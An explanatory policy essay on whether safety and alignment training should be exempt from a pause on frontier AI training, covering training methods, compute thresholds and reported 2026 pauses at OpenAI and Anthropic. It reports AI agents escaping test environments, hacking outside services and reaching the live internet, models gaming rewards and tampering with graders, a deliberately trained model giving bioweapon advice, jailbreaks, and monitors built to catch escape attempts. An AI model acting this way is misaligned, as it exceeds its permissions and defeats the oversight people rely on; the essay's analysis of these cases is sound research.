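# Whether Safety and Alignment Training Should Be Exempt from a Pause on Frontier AI Training

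## What a training pause stops and what safety training involves

A training pause is a voluntary or imposed halt to some or all training of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Supporters want a pause in order to gain time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the dangers a halt is meant to hold off: AI systems that pursue unintended goals and escape human control, misuse by people who want weapons, war between states racing for the technology, and extreme concentration of power. But developers also use training to make models safer, for example by teaching them to refuse requests for help with a weapon, to tell the truth, or to do what users meant. A safety exemption would let this training continue while other training stops, and proposals for a pause differ on whether to include one.

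Suppose a pause is in force, and a developer learns that the model it already sells will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen if the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. The developer can withdraw the model, but then people who use it for other purposes lose it too. It can add a filter, though a rephrased request may get past it. Or it can retrain the model to decline, which means changing a frontier model through the process the pause is meant to stop. Whether the developer may do this depends on which training the pause covers.

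### How developers make a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these in many small steps so that the model's output scores better on some measure. Running the model without changing its parameters is called inference. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run is its training compute.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most compute. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The loss, which measures prediction error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes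 it as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. A raw model does little besides continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. It often begins with fine-tuning on examples. Staff collect good conversations and train the model to predict the answers in them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that fine-tuning uses the same basic operations as pretraining and differs only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects.

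In preference training, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a human or AI judge picks the best one, and training makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a math or programming problem many times, a program rather than a judge checks each result, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

Developers train skill and good conduct in the same part of this process. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a single reinforcement learning stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) notes that a developer may post-train for several aims at once, including refusal, so a version of the model from just before its safety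 training may never have existed. If a pause allowed only the safety part of post-training, such a developer would first have to separate that part from the rest.

### Kinds of safety training

Refusal training is the narrowest kind of safety training, and the one the developer in the pathogen case needs. Staff write or generate dangerous requests, including some framed as fiction, and pair each with a reply that declines. They also include harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and pair these with helpful replies, because a model trained only on refusals will start refusing everything. They then fine-tune the model on all these examples.

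Training on harmlessness preferences covers cases where a flat refusal is the wrong answer. For example, a user asks how to take revenge on a former partner. One answer drafts a threatening message, while the other takes the user's anger seriously and steers away from the threat, and the judge picks the second. Over many such comparisons, the model learns what to avoid and how strongly, and this carries over to situations nobody wrote out. The method is not specific to safety. Pistillo and Villalobos cite OpenAI's work with GPT-3, which used training on human feedback to make the model follow many kinds of written instructions.

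Some developers replace most of the human judges with written principles, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI. For example, the model might be given a request for a way to track a colleague's phone and a principle against helping anyone spy on others. The model drafts a reply, criticises it in light of the principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten reply. In a later step, an AI judge instructed with the principles chooses between pairs of answers, and the developer uses those choices in preference training.

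Training for honesty and other general traits is the broadest kind of safety training. For example, when a coding assistant writes a program that fails two of its tests, training rewards a reply that reports the failures over one that announces success. Developers use similar training to discourage flattery and to teach models to follow the user's intent where the instructions leave a gap. Reporting failures accurately also makes a coding assistant more useful, so this kind of safety training is the hardest to separate from ordinary product improvement. It also bears most directly on the loss of human control that Barnett and colleagues put at the top of their list. An exemption for refusal training alone would be fairly easy to write, but it would leave out much of what the people most worried about AI want done.

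### Safety work that changes no parameters

Much safety work involves no training of the model. Evaluation means running the model on test prompts and recording what it does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests of honesty, user wellbeing, safety when the model acts as an agent, and safeguards against misuse, along with a long assessment of its alignment. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to learn how it produces its output. Filters are separate programs that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Monitoring means watching a model while customers or the developer's own staff use it.

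All of this is inference, or analysis of it, and a pause on training need not touch it. The most detailed draft of a pause treaty draws the line in the same place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, and they name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as cases of it. They leave prompting and other methods that do not change a trained model's parameters out of the methods of frontier development that the draft covers. So under most pauses the developer with the pathogen problem can add its filter the same afternoon. (If the filter is itself a trained model, building it takes a training run, but usually a small one on a different and much weaker model.)

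How much filters and monitoring help depends on the problem. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safeguards, which prevent dangerous use of a model, separately from alignment, which means that the model doesn't cause harm of its own accord and follows the company's written constitution. Filters and monitoring work quite well against misuse, but less well against a model that itself behaves badly, because someone has to know what to look for.

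A strict ban on training would also stop some evaluations, because they require a training run. To find out what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals, a developer may have to make a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* recommends making one where none exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks to catch any that deliberately underperform when tested. The purpose of these runs is measurement, but they change the model's parameters and can produce a model that is more willing to do dangerous work, or better at it, than the one on sale.

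Safety research is a broader category than safety training or evaluation. Safety training applies a method to a model that people will use, evaluation measures a model, and safety research looks for better ways to do either. Safety research may involve no training, as with much interpretability work, or hundreds of small training runs on test models that nobody will deploy. An exemption written for one of these activities does not automatically cover the others.

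### Three scopes of pause

Governments and companies can pause different parts of this process. Barnett and colleagues distinguish between the powers to restrict training, post-training, and inference, and add that limits on research into better algorithms may also be necessary. The pauses proposed or tried so far fall roughly into three groups by scope.

The narrowest pause stops only pretraining. Anthropic's delay in late 2026 was of this type. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The exemption question hardly comes up under such a pause, because the developer with the pathogen problem may retrain as much as it likes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also continues, so a developer may still train a better programmer or a better hacker. *Mechanisms to Verify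 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance, concentrates on pretraining but warns that substantial danger will probably come from post-training or from inference on existing models. If that is right, a pretraining pause protects safety training but leaves much of the danger in place.

The most common pause design bans all training above a certain size. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, gives the example of a ban on models that use more training compute than GPT-4. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block training runs beyond a critical amount of compute.

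Under a ban of this kind the fate of a safety run depends on arithmetic. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has three limits:

- Below 10^22 FLOP a developer may train without telling anyone. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach this limit in about a week.
- Above 10^22 FLOP the developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
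- The draft prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and post-training runs above 10^23. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, and 10,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each to teach it to refuse the disguised pathogen request. One pass over the examples takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^7, or about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the first limit, so the developer could fix its model without approval. Reaching 10^22 FLOP would take around 17 billion tokens of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning takes more compute to teach the same behaviour, since the model has to generate many attempts to learn from, and a broad programme of honesty training on a large model could plausibly need approval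 or exceed the post-training limit. At that scale the approved list also matters, because a new method of safety training would not be on it yet.

The draft treaty has little effect on small safety runs because Scher and colleagues gave post-training its own limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only some of which specify a compute threshold. Any such threshold needs a rule for training that comes after pretraining. If the rule adds later training to the compute already used, every frontier model starts over the threshold, and even a tiny refusal run is illegal. If the rule ignores later training, a developer can push a model well past the intended limit by fine-tuning it. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the 2023 US executive order on AI did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its reporting threshold,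 and they recommended counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have regulated a frontier model as a new one if it was fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 300 times the level at which the draft treaty bans post-training. Small safety runs would fall below both of these thresholds, but very large ones would not.

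The widest scope covers all work that raises capability, whatever its size and whether or not it involves training. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that combines a compute limit with restrictions on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and the draft treaty has similar restrictions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing all AI research and development as soon as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also wants to control capability, but he rejects a stop and asks for slower improvement so that work on the risks can keep up.

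The exemption question is hardest here because a safety run is no longer exempt just for being small. Its exemption depends on whether it makes the model more capable, which someone has to judge. A new training algorithm meant to improve honesty could fall under the research restrictions if it also made models better at programming. The way an authority enforces the pause can also unintentionally determine whether safety training is allowed. The simplest version proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. That would stop the refusal run. Taken literally, it would also stop the company's own evaluations and interpretability work, which no one meant to pause. The group would like to reserve some compute for safety even then, but thinks this would be complicated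 because safety research and capability research are so difficult to tell apart.

### The options

A full exemption would allow safety training of any size. The developer in the pathogen case could retrain its model immediately, as could a developer with a very large honesty programme. Because safety training is defined by its aim, whether a training run is exempt would depend largely on the aim the developer declares.

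Without an exemption, a pause applies to training runs regardless of their purpose. Developers can still use filters, monitor the model or withdraw it, and carry out any training runs too small to be covered. A pause that covers only runs above a high size threshold may allow nearly all the training needed to fix a model's refusals, while a ban on all work that raises capability could allow none of it.

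An authority can permit training within limits in several ways. It can approve runs one by one, roughly as Scher and colleagues propose. Their technical body may exempt activities that its director judges safe, even above the main limit. Their examples include safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not safety training, so its supporters would have to justify an exemption separately. Or the authority can set a budget and attach conditions to it. The AI Futures Project proposes a scheme of this kind for the period after a full pause. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, for example a quarter, to safety research and publish the code and results, with few exceptions. A company that used the budget to improve its products would therefore be sharing the improvements with its competitors.

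## What the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses of 2026 stopped and what continued

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily halted part of their own training twice. These pauses show which work developers stop when they choose to pause, and whether they let safety work continue. They don't test what a government or treaty body would have to do, because each company wrote its own rule, applied it and decided when to lift it.

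### OpenAI's pause of July and August

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On 20 July, after discovering this, OpenAI shut down the container service it uses for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

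OpenAI published its main account, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. It attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded from preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. From then on OpenAI ran Astra only in its most secure research environments and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

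OpenAI said it paused because its monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing and testing such models internally. It used the time to isolate risky workloads from the internet, attack its own systems to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on its stronger models. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the inference it covers.

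OpenAI did not stop all training on its strongest models. While its largest run was on hold, it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before deciding whether to go ahead with that run.

Many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI had moved them into the more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first. This priority was weaker than an exemption because safety runs still had to meet the same security standard as any other run before starting.

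Some of the work on Astra in this period was ordinary safety training. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the safeguards OpenAI added after the break-in included training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. In tests built from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting where they could cheat by attacking the security infrastructure around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so these figures don't measure how much the training done during the slowdown contributed.

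OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, measured by allocated chips, went to testing safety and security improvements. In the week after the new restrictions of 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips counted, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's explanation is that researchers found other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra. It did not disclose how much of the redirected compute went to safety work. A pause that restricts one model but not the developer's other training may therefore reduce the overall amount of training very little.

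OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, so size alone did not decide what could resume. Six days after the restart, it released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described as the product of the company's largest training run so far. The paused run was for future versions of Astra, not the version released. When it announced the restart, OpenAI did not say what the smaller runs had shown or what result would have kept the large one on hold.

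### OpenAI's second pause, in September

The new controls failed within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses).

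This pause was broader than the one in the summer. It included evaluations, which most pause proposals would allow, and IANS reported no exception for safety work. How much safety training it stopped depends on whether "with tool-use" applies to training or only to inference. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of its best models, including refusal training. If it also applies to training, OpenAI could still have fine-tuned a model on written examples of refusals, because that involves no tools. An outside inspector would have needed to know which reading was right.

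### Anthropic's pause of reinforcement learning

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too, and news reports followed over the next two days.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the pause to two sets of events. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had left an outside evaluator's test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during one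 of its own tests.

Anthropic paused hacking evaluations of its unreleased models, though it paused the internal ones only briefly. It also paused training these models in "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, such as a simulated computer network, and the program that scores the result.) During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to probe or escape its environment. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still on hold until staff could review them by hand, and others until a newer version of the classifier was ready.

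Whether an environment was paused depended on its risk, not its purpose. Environments that taught ordinary programming, or honesty in a low-risk setting, could have stayed in use. A safety exercise that gave the model hacking tools would presumably have stopped.

Months earlier, in April, Anthropic had begun redirecting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining or reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards. In April it also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and checked the existing ones. It flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and returned those to use only after fixing them.

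In the same post, Anthropic said it suspected that environments which reward cheating had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe. Anthropic could hardly have obtained this evidence about a cause of misbehaviour from inference alone. But the experiment made a model more dangerous on purpose, so a safety exemption limited to training that aims at safer behaviour would have excluded it.

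### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough, which Anthropic itself will judge.

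Anthropic's delay covers pretraining only, and Amodei announced no halt to post-training. In a footnote, he said that smaller-scale research and development had continued and would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic did not disclose what it did with the computing power it would have used for pretraining.

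Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. This matters for a safety exemption because these staff know how to make models more capable and bring those skills and methods to their safety work.

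In the same essay, Amodei gave three reasons for calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this. He proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and a way to slow the whole frontier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he suggested slowing the frontier by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" when safety and security have not improved to match.

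Under Amodei's alternative, legislators would still have to decide which training to exempt. A developer blocked at such a threshold would have to make its model safer before continuing, and for many problems that requires training.

The speed limit comes closer than any of the four pauses to a rule based on purpose. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. The limit applies to capability research, so the company could presumably use the new model for alignment research from the first day. Anthropic will then have to decide which projects are capability research and which are alignment research.

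### The four pauses compared

| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in; evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Agent reached the live internet during training | Unauthorised access in hacking tests | No incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference on the most capable models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and hacking evaluations, on unreleased models | Pretraining of the next model |
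| Length | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Until the company had met its conditions | Several weeks; some environments longer | At least six weeks |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations; work on other models | Work on less capable models | Lower-risk reinforcement learning | Smaller-scale research and development; no halt to post-training announced |
| Stated purpose | Stronger monitoring, alignment and security | Closing a gap in network controls | Better containment and monitoring | Better security and alignment |
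| Condition for resuming | New safety and security requirements in place | Gap closed; more red-teaming | Classifier in place; manual review of some environments | Company satisfied with its progress |
| Staff or compute moved to safety | Most Astra-class reinforcement learning from 20 July to 6 August tested safety and security changes | Not disclosed | About 150 engineers, from April | Dozens of staff, then over 100 more; compute not disclosed |
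| Definition of "safety training" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Outside check on what could continue | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The companies decided what to pause based on the size of a run, the stage of training, the capability of the model, its access to tools or the risk of the environment. An outsider with enough access could check most of these without asking what the run was for. A run's purpose affected only the order in which OpenAI moved its workloads. Neither company had to say whether, for example, training a coding assistant to report its failed tests counts as safety training.

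Outside groups examined the incidents to explain what the agents had done. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had brought in Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and that both companies were working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By November Anthropic also had embedded evaluators, who might one day judge such runs, but it did not disclose whether they had checked what continued during the delay.

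### Reactions

Many people who want slower development welcomed the pauses and asked for more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were "a good first step". He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of one-off decisions, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Axios said more bluntly that little had changed in August and that neither company was stopping.

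The pretraining delay divided people more sharply. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research and development went on in the meantime, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Pretraining is one step in making a better model, and a company that has to wait to start it can still prepare for it. Lifland expected the 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

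A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised a related doubt, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and compute for post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that moving so many researchers to safety was a real sacrifice, and that a sham pause announced so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported parts of Amodei's plan for legislation but objected to the strategy behind it, in which Anthropic hopes to lead the industry by example in a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

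### When a pause needs some training to continue

How much training a pause has to allow depends partly on what would end it. OpenAI's September pause was to end once the company had repaired and tested its network filtering. That work is engineering and red-teaming, which don't require further training of the model. Anthropic's August pause was similar, since a classifier and a manual review make an environment safer without changing the frontier model. A company that pauses for reasons like these can do without a safety exemption during the repairs, although any fault in its models' behaviour that needs retraining will have to wait.

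OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead with the largest run it had put on hold in August. Testing existing models can provide some of that evidence, but a developer has to train a model with a new way of scoring honesty to find out whether it makes the model more honest or just better at looking honest. In February, for example, Anthropic threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had been adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Nobody had planned for that behaviour, and it appeared only because the training run took place.

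If a pause ends only when there is better evidence of alignment, its drafters probably have to build in an exemption for some training, because developers might otherwise have no way to produce that evidence. This argument supports only as much training as the evidence requires, which may be much less than a full exemption would allow. OpenAI called its own runs "smaller-scale" but did not say how large they were, so regulators cannot use its experience to set the limit.

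## The case for letting safety training continue

Most people who call for a pause want to give safety work time to catch up with capabilities. A pause that also stopped safety training would hold back some of that work. Supporters of an exemption also point out that people will keep using existing models during a pause, so developers will still have faults to fix. They add that researchers learn much of what they know about alignment by training models and observing the results.

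### Time for safety to catch up

The best-known call for a pause included something close to a safety exemption. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by more than 31,000 people, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked them to refocus their research on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The institute wanted to pause only the race towards ever-larger models, not AI development in general, and Fortune (2023) took this to mean that developers could keep refining their existing systems.

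The clause covers much more than safety. Accuracy, the first item on the list, is a capability, because a model that makes fewer mistakes about chemistry is more useful to both a pharmacist and a poisoner. The institute could word the clause loosely because it suggested, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), applying the pause to training runs above some amount of compute. A small run to retrain GPT-4 would then have been legal whatever its purpose, as long as the rule did not also count the compute GPT-4 had already used. A pause on all work that raises capability could not use the clause unchanged, because half the list might count as capability work.

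The institute's precedent was the halt biologists called to recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists and officials who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 prohibited some experiments and wrote rules for doing others safely. This is a precedent for letting some work continue during a halt. But the Asilomar rules sorted experiments by hazard, whereas a safety exemption sorts training by purpose.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, develops the argument in more detail in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He names three abilities a civilisation needs to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it, and a pause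 is one form of it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the simple model behind this scheme. The safety range is the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the level the developer has reached. Development is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier. A perfect pause would hold the frontier still, but only safety progress can raise the safety range. If the pause also stops safety work, the developer ends it with the same gap between the two that it had at the start.

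Carlsmith also roughly estimates how much a delay would have to reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose that safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, an assumption that strongly favours hurrying. Another year of delay is then worth it if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one cares more about the survival of civilisation or the lives of people now living. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. Nick Bostrom, whose version of the calculation he discusses, finds that even if the risk starts at 99%, the case for waiting depends roughly on how fast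 the risk falls. So if a ban on safety training almost stopped the risk from falling, and nothing else brought it down, the pause would be hard to justify even for someone who thought the danger very great.

A pause may not last long, either. Carlsmith cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer outside the pause with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The pause might slow this progress, and AI systems that do research might speed it up. With so little time available, Carlsmith considers the "key goal" of capability restraint to be allowing "actual alignment research on actual AI systems", including research that AI systems carry out themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence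 Research Institute (MIRI) would rather spend the time on making people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers can solve the problem.

Carlsmith prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards a developer must meet before moving on, and he doesn't expect a single pause to settle alignment. A developer that falls short may have to retrain its model, as with the thresholds Amodei proposes. The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in September 2025, and about 134,000 people have signed it. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. That consensus would also depend partly on evidence from training.

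A pause without safety training would still have its uses. Interpretability research, security work, evaluations that only run existing models, and political negotiations could all continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that works as intended, a preventive war over the technology, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. Better alignment would remove only the takeover risk. Preventing the others depends at least partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop but don't need a training run. Someone who wants a pause mainly to negotiate an agreement between the United States and China therefore loses little by refusing an exemption, but someone who wants time to solve alignment may lose most of the benefit.

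### Moving resources into safety

Stopping dangerous work also frees chips and skilled people, and someone has to decide how to reassign them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a plan for this. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve.

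Under the proposal, experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to one of two areas. It could spread the benefits of AI more widely, by running existing models for more customers or building new applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Or it could work on making further automation safer, by improving the models or making society more resilient to what they can do.

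Suppose a company's models begin to design and run most of its training experiments, and that this crosses the threshold. A plain ban would stop the experiments and leave the chips idle. The proposal would have the company use the chips to serve customers, or to find out why its models cheat on tests and train them not to. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines for this in advance. The guidelines would cover thresholds, human oversight, preferred alignment techniques, the split of resources between capability research and safety, and a plan for moving researchers and compute without ruining the companies. The centre could also subsidise compute for alignment teams.

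Some evidence suggests that the redirected resources could do useful work. Fist and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. If results like this hold up on other problems, a company that stops using its compute for capability research could do a lot of safety research with it. However, this result comes from a single project where performance was easy to measure, and it is much harder to measure whether a model that looks aligned really is.

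Unlike most calls for a pause, the proposal by Fist and colleagues supports safety work partly so that automated AI research can continue. They accept that even paced research might improve AI much faster than today. Someone who wants a long halt would see this as preparation for the next big advance in AI. The two permitted areas are also broad. Building new applications involves training that has nothing to do with safety, and someone would still have to judge whether a project to "improve model safety" was really about safety.

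They don't think the current level of automation justifies carrying out their idea. Their follow-up post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, says they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially as governments might regulate badly. But they fear that without a plan, a frightened public will demand something cruder, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. The ban would slow AI research but also prevent people from using the new computing power for anything else, including safety.

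### Repairing models that stay in use

During a training pause, the developer in the pathogen case still has its faulty model in service. Normally it could retrain the model or tolerate the fault until a better-trained successor was ready. A pause blocks the successor, which makes retraining more important.

The longer a pause lasts, the more repairs existing models will need, because users keep finding new jailbreaks and biologists keep publishing methods that no refusal example from before the pause could cover. A model can also become more dangerous while its parameters stay the same, because models do better when they have enough computing power to draft many answers, compare them and check their own work. Nora Belrose, who then led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, pointed out in 2023 that the computing power per dollar of graphics chips had been doubling every two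 and a half years. If that continued through a five-year pause, the same money would buy four times as much inference by the end.

Holden Karnofsky argued in *We're not ready* (2023) that if thieves stole a model's parameters and spread them widely, it would be hard to rule out that the model would become more dangerous later through post-training enhancements. This is a reason to want better safeguards for old models, but it also counts against a loose exemption, because permission to retrain an old model for repairs would let developers use one of the main tools for making it more capable.

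Opponents of an exemption can answer that developers have other ways to deal with a faulty model. This is a good answer in the pathogen case, because a filter that checks the model's replies as well as the requests can often detect instructions for growing a pathogen, however the user framed the question, and the developer can update the filter every day. Filters are much less useful when nothing in the text looks wrong. If a coding assistant reports success after its program has failed two tests, a filter would have to run the tests to detect the false claim. An agent that takes a series of harmless-looking steps towards something its user never wanted is just as hard to catch with a filter.

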